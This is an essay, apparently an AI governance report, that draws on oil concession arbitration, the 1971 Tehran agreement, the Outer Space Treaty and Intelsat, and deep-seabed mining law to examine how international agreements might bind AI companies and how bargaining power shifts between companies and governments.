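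The reasoning would apply to an AI company that signed a contract with a foreign government or an international laboratory. Its home state could sponsor the talks, announce the result and send the text to the United Nations, and still owe the other side nothing under the contract. If the other governments wanted a promise from the home state, they would need that state's own signature.

Oil companies later relied on international law without a treaty. In September 1973 Libya nationalized 51% of the interests of nine oil companies, and in February 1974 it took the rest from three of them, including two subsidiaries of Texaco and Standard Oil of California. The two subsidiaries invoked the arbitration clause in their concessions. Libya refused to take part, so the president of the International Court of Justice appointed a sole arbitrator, the French law professor René-Jean Dupuy, as the concessions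 allowed.

Dupuy decided *Texaco v. Libya* in January 1977. The contracts' governing-law clause applied Libyan law only so far as it agreed with international law, and otherwise general principles of law. Libya had also agreed to arbitration outside its courts and promised not to change the companies' rights without their consent. Dupuy concluded that these terms placed the contracts under international law. He held that a company had a limited international capacity, which let it invoke international law directly against Libya to interpret and enforce its contract, but did not make it the equal of a state or its contract a treaty. He found that Libya had broken its obligations and ordered it to restore the concessions.

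The judgment and the award are compatible because the Court had asked whether a contract with a company bound Iran to Britain, while Dupuy asked what law bound Libya to the company. His answer was still controversial, because many developing countries held that a state could not sign away its power over its own resources. The UN General Assembly had adopted a charter in 1974 that left compensation to national law, but Dupuy gave it little weight because the main industrial countries had not supported it. In cases that BP and the American company Liamco brought over Libyan nationalizations, two other arbitrators awarded money but refused to order the concessions restored.

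Even Texaco and its partner never got their concessions back. They settled later in 1977 for about $152 million worth of crude oil. An AI company could obtain similar protection by writing international law and arbitration into its contract. On this evidence, the protection would get the company compensation, which it might value a good deal, but would not stop a determined government from taking over.

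### The Tehran agreement of 1971

The nearest precedent for companies bargaining as a bloc with a bloc of states is the agreement signed at Tehran in February 1971. The states were the six Persian Gulf members of OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries. OPEC, founded in 1960, had until then won only small increases in its members' oil income.

After a military coup in 1969, Libya's new government ordered production cuts and concentrated on Occidental Petroleum, an American company with almost no oil elsewhere. According to Petrini, Occidental's chief executive asked Exxon for replacement oil at cost, but Exxon offered it at the normal price. Occidental gave in to Libya in September 1970, and the other companies followed within weeks. The Gulf states then obtained increases of their own, and Libya asked for more. The companies called this leapfrogging and saw no end to it.

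On 11 January 1971 the major oil companies met the smaller ones, known as independents, in New York. They drafted a joint message offering OPEC higher prices in a five-year agreement if all its members negotiated together. Fifteen companies also signed a Libyan Producers Agreement, promising to help any signatory whose output Libya cut. This gave the independents the protection that Exxon had refused Occidental six months before. Chief executives set the strategy from New York, and a London Policy Group followed the talks day by day.

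American competitors could commit a crime by agreeing on prices and dividing up production. John McCloy, the lawyer for the major oil companies, therefore asked the Justice Department for Business Review Letters, which state whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Libyan arrangement, the letters let the companies pool production, settle a price structure and negotiate jointly. The Justice Department issued the letters for specific crises, and the companies had to report to it through McCloy.

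Petrini dates the clearance to 13 January. In *Telegram From the Under Secretary of State (Irwin)*, John Irwin, whom President Nixon had sent to the Gulf, reports telling the Shah of Iran that limited assurances had come only on 15 January. Either date was too late for the opening session in Tehran on 12 January. The company representatives arrived without an offer, and the meeting broke up after two hours. The Shah had already threatened to stop production.

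The common front did not last much longer. The Gulf states refused to negotiate alongside Libya, but promised Irwin that they would keep a five-year agreement whatever terms Libya obtained. The majors had most of their oil in the Gulf and were inclined to accept. The independents, whose oil was in Libya, suspected that the majors would sacrifice them. Another State Department *Editorial Note* records that they told an American official they had joined the majors "to save their skins". The companies gave way and split their negotiating team in two.

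The US government encouraged both sides but would not bargain. At the end of January, in a message quoted by the GAO (the audit office of the US Congress), the State Department said that the government was in no position to judge the companies' offers and that it was for the companies to decide whether they had to break off the talks. The talks broke down at the beginning of February, and the producing countries set a deadline of the 15th. On the 12th the companies' spokesman, George Piercy of Exxon, told Western diplomats that the companies had "collapsed" and met virtually all the demands, according to the State Department's *Oil Situation (Briefing by Companies)* (1971). The parties signed two days later.

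Under the main terms, the posted price, a reference figure governments used to calculate their tax, rose immediately by 35 cents a barrel. It would then rise by 5 cents plus 2.5% for inflation every year until 1975. The tax rate went from 50% to 55%, a rate most of the countries had already secured. OPEC had originally asked for 54 cents and the companies had offered 15. With the other adjustments, the posted price of Iranian light crude rose by almost 49 cents. Time magazine put the extra cost to the companies at $1.2 billion in the first year.

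In return the companies got five years of fixed terms, no backdated payments and a promise that the Gulf states would not demand more if producers elsewhere won better terms. Some oilmen doubted that the agreement would last five years, according to *OPEC Oil* (1971), an American intelligence note written four days after the signing.

The doubts about the five-year Tehran agreement were justified, as it lasted 32 months. A week after the signing, officials from Saudi Arabia and Iraq, both parties to the agreement, were in Libya helping it negotiate, and Libya threatened that they would all cut production together. The State Department's *Consortium Agreement with Iran* reports that in July Iran obtained a port fee worth $12–15 million a year, outside the terms of the agreement. A further agreement in January 1972 raised prices to make up for the devaluation of the dollar. That December several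 Gulf states won a 25% share in the companies' operations, which was to reach 51% by 1983. The State Department believed this demand was contrary to the Tehran agreement but thought the companies would have to accommodate it. In October 1973 the six Gulf states broke off new price talks and unilaterally raised posted prices by about 66%.

No consuming government had signed the Tehran agreement, so none could demand that the Gulf states keep it. In 1951 the companies could replace Iran's oil with oil from other countries, but by 1973 they had lost that leverage because demand had caught up with supply and those countries were in OPEC too.

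A negotiator for one of the independent oil companies called the agreement an "unmitigated disaster", but a former Shell executive disagreed. Petrini finds some truth in both views. The companies lost control of the trade but kept their profits, because they could pass on the higher payments to their customers. After the settlements at Tehran and Tripoli, European prices for refined products rose by between 50% and 100%. The Shah had suggested linking posted prices to the prices of refined products, so that the producers would gain whenever the companies charged more. Piercy feared that this would freeze the companies' margins.

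European and Japanese consumers paid for a deal they had no say in. Their governments had left the negotiations to the companies, and several now began to seek their own oil deals. Governments that let AI companies negotiate for them would run the same risk, because a company can accept almost any term if it can pass the cost on to its customers. A bloc of AI companies would have fewer members than the oil bloc, so it should be easier to hold together. It could still split, as the oil companies did, if one member earned most of its money from a government that offered it separate terms.

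### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon argued that such agreements decay because the company loses bargaining power once it has invested, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. Before investing, the company can go elsewhere. The government does not know whether there is any oil and has neither the money nor the skill to find out, so it offers generous terms. Once the company has drilled wells and laid pipelines, it cannot take them away. The risk that justified the terms is gone, and they begin to look exploitative. Local engineers learn the work, and rival companies offer to do it for less. The government then reopens the contract, and the company accepts because it still earns more by staying than by leaving.

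D'Arcy's concession fits the first half of the theory very well. A bankrupt court sold most of Iran's oil for £40,000 in cash and shares plus a vaguely defined percentage of the profits, and every later Iranian government wanted to revise the deal. The events of 1951 fit less well. The company had already sunk its investment and Iran had taken possession of it, yet Iran lost because the oil companies still controlled the tankers and access to customers. A company's leverage falls only when the government can do without everything the company supplies. Oil-producing governments reached that point 20 years later, after new buyers had appeared and oil had become scarce.

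Manufacturing is another exception. Stephen Kobrin tested the theory in 1987 on American-owned factories in developing countries and found no general tendency for governments to win better terms over time, as they had in mining and oil. Governments gained bargaining power mainly where the technology was mature. A factory that depends on a steady supply of new designs from its parent company is worth much less to a government that seizes it.

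### Whether AI companies would lose their leverage

The theory applies best to the companies that own data centers. Buildings, power lines and cooling systems are hard to move, so the host government can tax or seize them. The chips would also be useful to a government that seized them, since they can run any developer's model. But chips go out of date within a few years, whereas an oil field can produce for decades. A government that demanded too much from the owners would keep the chips already installed but receive no new ones. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing power, have less to lose in any one place, though their long-term commitments to suppliers constrain them too.

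When a country buys access to a model running abroad, bargaining power may shift toward the company over time, the opposite of the pattern Vernon described. The company has invested almost nothing in the country, while ministries, banks and perhaps the army rebuild their work around the model. The company can then cut them off remotely in an afternoon, and its home government could order it to do so. Bringing Iran's economy to a crisis took two years, a coordinated refusal to buy its oil, and threats of lawsuits. The threat of a cutoff is weaker if the customer can switch to another developer or to a published model that it runs on its own machines, just as the majors' hold on the oil trade weakened when independents arrived.

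Unlike oil, an AI model can be copied. A government that seized or stole a model's weights would get the whole working product at once, and with enough chips it could run the model without the company's help. Iran had oil in 1951 but lacked the means to sell it, whereas a state that wanted a model for its own use would not need to sell anything. It would still lack the next model, however. If developers keep improving their systems quickly, the copy may fall well behind within a year, and the government will have reason to deal with the company again. In that case, the company would resemble Kobrin's factories more than the oil companies.

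The AI companies' leverage depends on continued progress, which a settlement might deliberately stop. If governments agreed to cap the capability of AI systems, no better model could replace the best permitted one. Inspectors would have time to learn how it worked, other developers would catch up, and a copy of the model would keep its value. The companies' bargaining position would then begin to weaken, much as the oil companies' did. The AI companies would therefore do best to ask for a seat, or a long contract with arbitration, before a cap took effect. Governments would do better to offer short terms or set a date for renegotiation, since they could expect to be stronger later.

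Even without a cap, staff know-how might not protect the companies indefinitely. As models do more of the research, whoever holds the weights has more of what is needed to build a successor. A government that obtained such a model and enough computing power might then be able to improve it itself, an ability no oil-producing state could have gained by capturing a well.

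## Private companies in the space treaties and Intelsat

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a government is responsible to other governments for what its companies do in space. An oil concession, by contrast, created duties between a company and the country that owned the oil, but none for the company's home state. The satellite organization Intelsat, founded in 1964, went further than the treaty and gave companies a formal seat. The American company Comsat signed an international agreement, held most of the votes under it and ran the system for some years.

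### How the superpowers let companies into space

The Soviet Union first proposed a declaration of principles for space in June 1962, according to Kolosov (1997), a Moscow professor of international law. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962) contains the version that Soviet delegates presented that September. The seventh point of that version reserved all activity in space "solely and exclusively" to states.

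The United States could not accept this. In July 1962 the telephone company AT&T had paid to launch its own satellite, Telstar. In August Congress passed an act to set up the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, which was formed in February 1963 and which COMSAT (1978) calls a "privately owned corporation". The American counterproposal of December 1962, reprinted in Christol's *The International Law of Outer Space*, made a state responsible for any launch from its territory or with its "assistance or permission", which implied that someone other than the state might launch. A new Soviet draft in April 1963 dropped the word "exclusively" but kept "solely by States".

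That summer *Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions*, a State Department memorandum by Cleveland and Meeker, suggested trying again. They thought the talks on a nuclear test ban, and Moscow's quarrel with China, might have made the Soviets more flexible. The Secretary of State agreed to give the Soviets an American paper, and parts of it went into the declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted unanimously in December 1963. Under the compromise in paragraph 5, private bodies could operate in space, but only with the "authorization and continuing supervision" of a state, and states were responsible for them (The World and Japan Database, 1963).

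The declaration was not binding, and Soviet officials kept arguing for the old position. *Report on National Space Law Seminar* (Hagan, 1966) describes a February 1966 meeting at which the Soviet diplomat Victor Karpov again said that only governments should act in space. Yet the draft treaty that the Soviet Union submitted a few months later included the compromise. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967) explains that Article VI of the treaty comes almost word for word from that draft. The American draft had nothing comparable. The American delegate asked only to replace "bodies corporate" with "entities", and there was no further debate on the two sentences about companies.

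The Space Review's *The Outer Space Treaty at 50* (2017) describes the result as a clever compromise, in which the Soviets kept states in charge and the Americans got a private space industry. The compromise required little change from the United States at the time, because federal agencies already regulated Comsat. But Dembling and Arons, both NASA lawyers, noticed that the duty to supervise had no end date, so even after private spaceflight became commonplace, the treaty would still forbid it without government supervision.

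### What Article VI requires

Article VI overrides the general rules of attribution in space. A government is responsible for "national activities" there no matter who carries them out, so it cannot excuse a breach of the treaty by showing that a company acted on its own.

The article is much vaguer about supervision. Dembling and Arons read it as requiring at least a license and rules that the government enforces. The treaty assigns supervision to the "appropriate" state but does not specify which state that is when a company registered in one country launches from another. It also gives companies no right to fly, and a government may refuse to authorize private activity at all, as SpaceNews points out.

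Whether the article binds companies directly is also disputed. Ground Based Space Matters, a space law blog, argues that in the United States it does not bind them until Congress passes a law. If that is right, other governments could have a claim against the United States over company activities that no statute lets it forbid, and the United States might have no claim against the company.

Supervision can also fail when the law is clear. In January 2018 a California start-up, Swarm Technologies, put four satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket. The American communications regulator had refused to license them because they might be too small for other operators to track. Nobody could bring the satellites back, and the company paid a $900,000 penalty. The regulator later licensed it to launch many more.

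### What the Liability Convention added

Article VII of the treaty makes a state liable for damage caused by an object if the state launches it, pays another to launch it, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. The negotiators left the details for later. Dembling and Arons recount that India asked whether "internationally liable" meant liable without proof of fault, but other delegates preferred to settle that in a separate agreement.

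That agreement was the Liability Convention of 1972, which the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* traces to an American proposal of June 1962. If a space object injures people or damages property on the ground, or hits an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay even if nobody was careless. If it damages another country's spacecraft in orbit, the launching state pays only if it or those for whom it is responsible were at fault. When several states take part in a launch, the victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them.

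One government brings the claim against another, and the victim does not have to sue the company first. If a year of diplomacy produces no settlement, either government can ask for a claims commission, but the commission's award is binding only if both have agreed that it will be.

The best-known claim concerned a government's satellite, so it did not test the rules on companies. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada asked for about C$6 million and accepted C$3 million in 1981.

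Governments can pass the cost on to launch companies. Since 1988, American law has required these companies to insure against damage to third parties, up to a maximum of $500 million. The government has promised to ask Congress for money to cover claims above the insured amount, up to a further limit. The foreign victim deals with a state that can pay, and the state has a financial reason to inspect its companies.

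A similar rule for AI would close much of the gap that due diligence leaves. But the convention works only if someone can trace the damage to a launch. Investigators can usually identify a piece of a satellite, but they would find it harder to show which model had helped with a cyberattack, especially if its developer had published the weights and somebody else had modified them.

### Intelsat's paired agreements

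Intelsat began in August 1964 with two documents, which Britain published together in HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Governments signed the first, and each then either signed the second, the Special Agreement, or named a "communications entity, public or private" to sign it. Britain chose its Postmaster General, while the United States and Japan chose companies, Comsat and Kokusai Denshin Denwa. When the Philippines joined in 1966, its signatory was the Philippine Communications Satellite Corporation, according to the Supreme Court E-Library's *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964).

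The signatories of the Special Agreement paid for the satellites and owned them jointly. Each signatory's quota fixed its share of the costs, the property and the votes on the governing committee. A signatory that was three months late with a payment lost its rights. Amendments needed the approval of two thirds of the signatories, and no amendment could impose new costs on a signatory without its consent. Comsat therefore had duties and rights of its own, including a say in any amendment.

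If the United States withdrew from the first agreement, Comsat would automatically leave the second. The committee could also treat a government as having withdrawn if its signatory did not pay. The agreements left relations between a government and its signatory to domestic law, so the other members had no say in what instructions the US government gave Comsat. Under the 1962 act, the president appointed three of the company's fifteen directors.

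Comsat started with 61% of the votes. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75% and Australia 2.75%. Another 13 signatories shared the remaining 11.9%. Comsat could win an ordinary vote alone if enough other members attended to make a quorum. On major questions, such as budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, a proposal needed the votes of the largest member plus another 12.5 percentage points, which initially came to 73.5%. The other members had 39% between them, so they could decide nothing without Comsat, but Comsat needed a few allies on major questions. The votes of France and West Germany together, at 12.2%, were not quite enough.

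The drafters also provided for deadlock. If the committee had not chosen the satellites for the first global system within 60 days, the votes required beyond Comsat's own fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. The same applied to the related budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so with their support Comsat could wait two months and then outvote all the European members combined. New members could not change this much, because their quotas together could not exceed 17%, so Comsat's share could fall only to about 50.6%.

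### Resistance to Comsat's double role

The 1964 agreement also named Comsat as manager. Comsat designed the system, chose contractors and operated the satellites, subject to the committee's general policies. The committee had to approve any contract above $500,000, but Comsat's representative cast 61% of the committee's votes.

Comsat also signed contracts for all the Intelsat signatories. Intelsat was at first a joint venture with no legal existence of its own, and the *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) describe Comsat as its authorized agent. Under that arrangement, the rights and obligations in a contract belonged to the individual signatories.

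European members complained that their money was supporting American industry. The agreement told the committee to spread contracts among the members roughly in proportion to their quotas, but only where bids were comparable in quality, price and timing. American manufacturers had more experience, and even a perfectly proportional division would have given them 61% of the work. In 1968 Comsat awarded the contract for the next series of satellites, Intelsat IV, to the American company Hughes Aircraft (*Comsat April 14, 1969 Meeting Materials*, 1969).

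The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat. According to Hagan, Karpov gave two reasons at the 1966 seminar: the dominant position of the United States ruled out equal participation, and Comsat was a private corporation. The first reason probably mattered more. Quotas were based on forecasts of international telephone traffic, and the Soviet Union had little, so its vote would have been very small even if an American ministry had taken Comsat's place. In 1971 it founded a rival organization, Intersputnik, with eight allies.

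Members could at least expect to renegotiate the 1964 terms, which were temporary. The committee had to report on permanent terms by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference. The United States had put forward its position in October 1967, according to *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*. The conference ran from February 1969 to May 1971. The governments had aimed to have the permanent terms in force by January 1970, but they took effect only in February 1973. The 1964 terms stayed in force until then, so the delay did not hurt Comsat.

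The new arrangement kept the pair of agreements, one among governments and an Operating Agreement among governments or the telecommunications bodies they designated (Government of Malta, 1971). But it considerably reduced Comsat's power.

| | 1964 terms | 1971 terms, in force from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Comsat's share | 61% at first, with a floor of about 50.6% | Tied to its use of the satellites, about a quarter by the early 1980s |
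| Limit on its vote | None | 40% |
| Major decisions | Comsat's votes plus 12.5 points | Two thirds of the votes from at least four board members, or all board members but three |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat under contract until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Legal form | Joint venture | Organization with its own legal personality |

The voting rule mattered more than the 40% limit, because Comsat could still have blocked a two-thirds majority with 40% of the votes. Under the new rule, the board could overrule Comsat, whatever its share, if all but three members agreed. Governments also gained an assembly in which each had one vote, but the board, where votes were based on investment, continued to run the business.

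The United States accepted these terms partly because they took effect gradually. Comsat kept its management work for six years, and as Comsat's share fell, Intelsat repaid it for the investment it gave up. The 1964 agreement had already promised that any permanent arrangement would protect the signatories' investments.

### Privatization

Intelsat's members had agreed to consult it before setting up competing international systems, to avoid causing it serious economic harm. In 1984 President Reagan declared that American systems separate from Intelsat were in the national interest, and the first competitor, PanAmSat, launched a satellite in 1988. Competitors objected to Intelsat's legal immunities and to its ties with national telephone companies, which often controlled access to their home markets. In March 2000 Congress passed a law that would restrict Intelsat's business in the United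 States unless it became a private company.

In July 2001, Intelsat transferred its satellites to a company based in Bermuda, and the signatories exchanged their quotas for shares. A small intergovernmental organization remained to check that the new company kept serving poor and remote countries. Lockheed Martin had bought Comsat in 2000. That same year Congress, which had created Comsat's seat by statute in 1962, used another statute to push the other members into ending the arrangement.

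### Two ways to bind a company

Article VI suits a prohibition because it applied automatically to companies that did not yet exist, such as SpaceX, and let two hostile governments agree without having to negotiate with each other's firms. Its weakness is that it relies on the home state to supervise its companies. If that state supervises badly, other governments can complain or claim compensation, but they cannot give the company orders.

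The Intelsat model is better suited to a joint enterprise that needs a company's money and skill. The company accepts duties directly, and other members can question its representative at meetings. They must also accept that the company has its own interests as an investor and contractor, and a rival power may refuse to join. For AI, this could mean an international laboratory that American companies help build while China stays outside. One such plan, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, borrows Intelsat's weighted voting but would let companies buy non-voting equity.

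Governments can combine the two models. Article VI also covers international organizations, and according to the United Nations record of the 1966 talks, the Soviet delegate insisted that both an organization and its member states be responsible for its actions. Comsat's signature on the second agreement therefore did not release the United States from its duties under the Outer Space Treaty. An AI company could likewise sign an operating agreement for a shared laboratory while its home state remained responsible for any forbidden training the company did elsewhere.

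Deciding which company should sign would be harder. Congress created Comsat to be the only American company in that role. Several AI companies already compete for the lead, and if the United States designated only one, that company would gain an advantage over the others. If it designated them all, they might vote against one another, or against their own government, unless American law required them to follow common instructions. With such a law, the other members would be dealing with a single American vote, much as they had in 1964.

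## Mining companies and the law of the deep seabed

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which the convention calls "the Area", needs a state to sponsor it and a contract with the International Seabed Authority. This combines the two arrangements used in space, because a state is responsible for the company, which also has duties of its own. No state may claim the Area or its minerals, which are the common heritage of mankind. The Authority, an organization of the convention's members based in Jamaica, decides who may explore and mine there. Nobody has yet mined the Area commercially.

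### Pioneer investors

Companies had much of the technology before the rules existed. They wanted to mine polymetallic nodules, lumps of nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese that lie mainly in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone of the Pacific. In the 1970s four consortia of American, Canadian, European and Japanese companies surveyed the zone, and in 1978 one of them raised several hundred tons of nodules from about 5,000 meters down. Governments had been negotiating the convention since 1973, and the consortia feared that a new international body would give their sites to somebody else. In 1980 the US Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which let an American agency license American companies until the United States joined a treaty.

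In April 1982 the negotiators adopted Resolution II with the convention to deal with early investors. It gave pioneer investor status to states and enterprises that spent at least $30 million on nodule exploration before January 1983, a threshold recorded in the UN Digital Library's *Pioneer investors*. At least a tenth of the money had to go to surveying the site in question. France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union, or one enterprise from each, could qualify, as could the four consortia. Developing countries had two more years to reach the threshold.

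A pioneer investor received the exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometers. *Pioneer investor duties considered* adds that the investor could count on a mining contract once the Authority existed. In return, the investor had to propose a site large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. A preparatory commission of states then chose one half and reserved it for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority was to run. Since the investor did not know which half it would keep, it had good reason to divide the site fairly. It also had to train staff for the Enterprise and gradually give up half of its area. The commission later waived some of the investors' duties in exchange for new ones, according to a 1994 United Nations report.

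A company could register only through a certifying state, which had to have signed the convention. That state confirmed the company's spending and took the role that a sponsor would have later. The United States, Britain and West Germany, home to many of the consortia's leading members, refused to sign, and none of the four consortia ever registered. They took American exploration licenses in 1984 instead. Pioneer investor status, though designed partly for private companies, went mostly to governments and state bodies. India received it first, in August 1987, three days after governments settled the last overlapping claims, and France, Japan and the Soviet Union followed in December (Kotlinski). China joined them in 1991, as did a joint organization that, according to *Sea law body approves consortium as pioneer investor*, Bulgaria, Cuba, Czechoslovakia, Poland and the Soviet Union backed.

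### The 1994 agreement

The conference had adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4. The United States voted against it, and Britain and West Germany were among the 17 that abstained. President Reagan accepted most of the text but not Part XI, the rules for the seabed. Those rules required a contractor to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it elsewhere. They also capped seabed production with a formula based on growth in world nickel demand, which protected countries with mines on land. The American government also objected that it had no guaranteed seat on the Council, the Authority's 36-member executive body, and that three quarters of the member states could later change the mining rules for everyone.

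In November 1993 the convention received the 60th ratification it needed to take effect. Nearly all 60 came from developing countries, which were about to have an Authority with very little money and almost none of the companies that could mine. Metal prices had also fallen, so the income these countries would give up by compromising was distant and uncertain. The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal talks on Part XI since 1990. Papers reprinted by the International Seabed Authority (2022) show that the draft agreement was still changing in June 1994. The General Assembly adopted the agreement on July 28, less than four months before the convention took effect.

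The 1994 agreement officially implements Part XI but cancels much of it. It ended the compulsory sale of technology, so the Enterprise has to buy technology on the open market or get it through joint ventures. It also replaced the production cap with rules against subsidies, and governments no longer had to finance the Enterprise's first mine. The United States, as the largest economy, could have a Council seat if it joined. The old consortia got another chance, since a sponsor could vouch for their competence by certifying that they had spent the same $30 million.

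Germany, Japan, Britain and most other industrial states then joined. The United States signed the agreement in 1994, but the Senate has never voted on the convention. Members elected Italy to the Council in July 2026 on the understanding that it would give up its seat to the United States if the United States joined, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

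Holding out (refusing consent to get better terms) had worked for the industrial states as a group. The other members had partly protected themselves by requiring that seven of the countries listed in Resolution II, at least five of them developed, accept the agreement before it could take effect. But they did not make their concessions depend on American ratification, so the United States, which had objected most, got those concessions without joining.

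### How a company gets a contract

A company first has to find a sponsoring state, which must be a member of the convention and must either have given the company its nationality or effectively control it. If the company has the nationality of one member and another member or its citizens control it, both are supposed to sponsor it. But members have never agreed on what "effective control" means, and some think that the place where a company is registered and regulated should decide this. Article 139, quoted in the NUS Centre for International Law's *Observations on the interface between the Authority and sponsoring States* (2019), requires the sponsor to ensure that the company follows the seabed rules.

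The company then submits a plan of work to the Authority. An applicant for nodules normally offers two sites of equal value, as the pioneers did, but a company sponsored by a developing country can instead ask for a site that an earlier applicant gave up. The Legal and Technical Commission, made up of 41 experts elected by the Council, reviews the plan. If the commission recommends approval, the plan is very hard to turn down, because the Council can refuse it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its voting blocs, such as the large mineral importers and the large investors.

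Finally, the company signs a 15-year exploration contract, which the Council can extend by five years at a time. The company agrees to obey the Authority's regulations and the decisions of its organs. The Authority can suspend or end the contract for serious and persistent violations. The company can sue the Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which consists of 11 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. If the sponsor withdraws, the company generally has six months to find another. In early 2026 there were 21 contractors, all limited to exploration because the Authority has not finished its rules for mining.

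### What a sponsor must do

In 2008 two companies, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), applied for sites reserved for developing countries, with Nauru and Tonga as their sponsors. Nauru, an island state of about 12,000 people, could not have paid for a serious accident on the seabed. In 2010 it proposed that the Council ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber what a sponsor was liable for. The Chamber answered unanimously the following February, in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States sponsoring persons and entities* (2011).

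The Chamber held that a sponsoring state must exercise due diligence, which requires it to pass and enforce laws. A contract with the company is not enough. The state also has direct duties, including applying a precautionary approach and ensuring that the company assesses environmental effects in advance. It is liable only if it breaches one of these duties and the breach causes damage. If the state has met its duties and the company cannot pay, the victims may get nothing. The Chamber suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to cover such damage.

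Nauru had hoped that developing countries would face lighter duties. The Chamber said that the same general standard applied to rich and poor sponsors, although particular rules could allow for differences in capability. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones in the hope of weaker supervision. It warned that the spread of such sponsors "of convenience" would undermine environmental protection. The term comes from flags of convenience, the practice of registering ships in lenient countries.

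NORI's position resembles what the Chamber feared. It has Nauruan nationality, but it now belongs to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm listed in New York, and Canada does not sponsor it. In 2019 the firm's chief executive addressed the Council from Nauru's seat. NORI argues that sponsorship lets a developing country take part in an industry it could not finance, which was one purpose of reserving sites. Both descriptions can be true. A small state that depends on one company for income and expertise will find it hard to discipline that company, however good its laws are.

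### The Metals Company's application to the United States

In 2021 Nauru used a clause in the 1994 agreement to give the Authority two years to complete its mining rules. The Authority missed the July 2023 deadline. In late March 2025, while the Council was meeting in Jamaica, The Metals Company's American subsidiary, TMC USA, announced that it would seek permission to mine under the 1980 American act. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, replied that "any unilateral action on deep-sea mining would constitute a violation of international law". On April 24 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up such permits.

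TMC USA applied to the US ocean agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), for many of the same areas that its sister companies held under contracts with the Authority, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Applications under the American act also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometers of the sites reserved for the Enterprise and developing countries.

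The Council responded in July 2025 by ordering an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their contracts. All 21 contractors replied that they knew of no risk of a breach, and NORI added that the Council's order was unlawful. According to ITLOS's *Case concerning an inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the Legal and Technical Commission then asked NORI in March 2026 whether it had done or planned anything that might help someone appropriate the Area's minerals outside the convention, and whether this included sharing its exploration data. The question about data matters because Greenpeace says that TMC USA's application used data collected under the Authority's contracts. NORI asked for the legal basis of the questions and sued in June.

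This was the Chamber's first contentious case. The Authority tried to keep Nauru out of the preliminary hearing, but the judges gave Nauru 30 minutes to speak. On July 18 they rejected NORI's request to suspend the inquiry but ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions. They also observed that a contractor has no title of its own to the minerals and may do only what its contract and the convention allow. They have not yet decided whether the Authority violated NORI's rights.

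The Metals Company welcomed the orders as protection for its subsidiaries in *TMC welcomes unanimous decisions* (2026). The International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* stressed that the inquiry "remains in effect". Nauru's government presented the ruling as a victory for NORI, according to the Pacific news agency PINA. As NORI's sponsor, Nauru is responsible for making sure the company follows the rules, but it was backing the company against the regulator.

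On July 20, two days before NORI's contract was due to expire, the Council extended it for five years. France, Germany and several other members said the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. Greenpeace International (2026) called it a reward, and objected to a decision to let contractors attend the Authority's meetings as observers. Observer status would give companies a seat of their own, though a weak one. Previously they had relied on friendly delegations.

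Members of the International Seabed Authority agreed that only the Authority may regulate mining in the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, but not on what to do about the United States. They discussed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but put off the decision. The American delegation said in July that the United States had approved nothing and had only announced receiving applications. By then 46 countries wanted a pause or a ban on deep-sea mining, but a ban would not bind the United States.

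A few governments could do more by themselves. The Swiss-Dutch company Allseas, a large shareholder in The Metals Company, signed a contract in May 2026 to run its mining equipment. André Nollkaemper, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, argues that the Netherlands is therefore already obliged to intervene. Greenpeace Netherlands commissioned his legal opinion, according to Marine Technology News' *Greenpeace Challenges Dutch Government on Deepsea Mining* (2026).

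The American process has moved faster than the Authority's. NOAA published TMC USA's combined application for exploration and mining in August. On September 30 two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application without releasing the documents the public needed to judge it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In early November the company said it expected a decision on both the license and the mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The Legal and Technical Commission has until the summer of 2027 just to give NORI the information the judges ordered. Other companies are also following the American route. Schuler's *NOAA Advances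 Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026) reports that Deep Sea Minerals Corp.'s application passed an early check in June.

### What made exit possible

The Metals Company could look for another regulator because the United States had stayed outside the convention and kept a licensing law from 1980. Members of the convention must not recognize claims to minerals taken outside the Authority's rules. The United States has made no such promise, and its 1980 act treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas. A license from a small non-member would be worth much less, because American permission comes with access to a large metals market and the backing of a government that other countries hesitate to punish.

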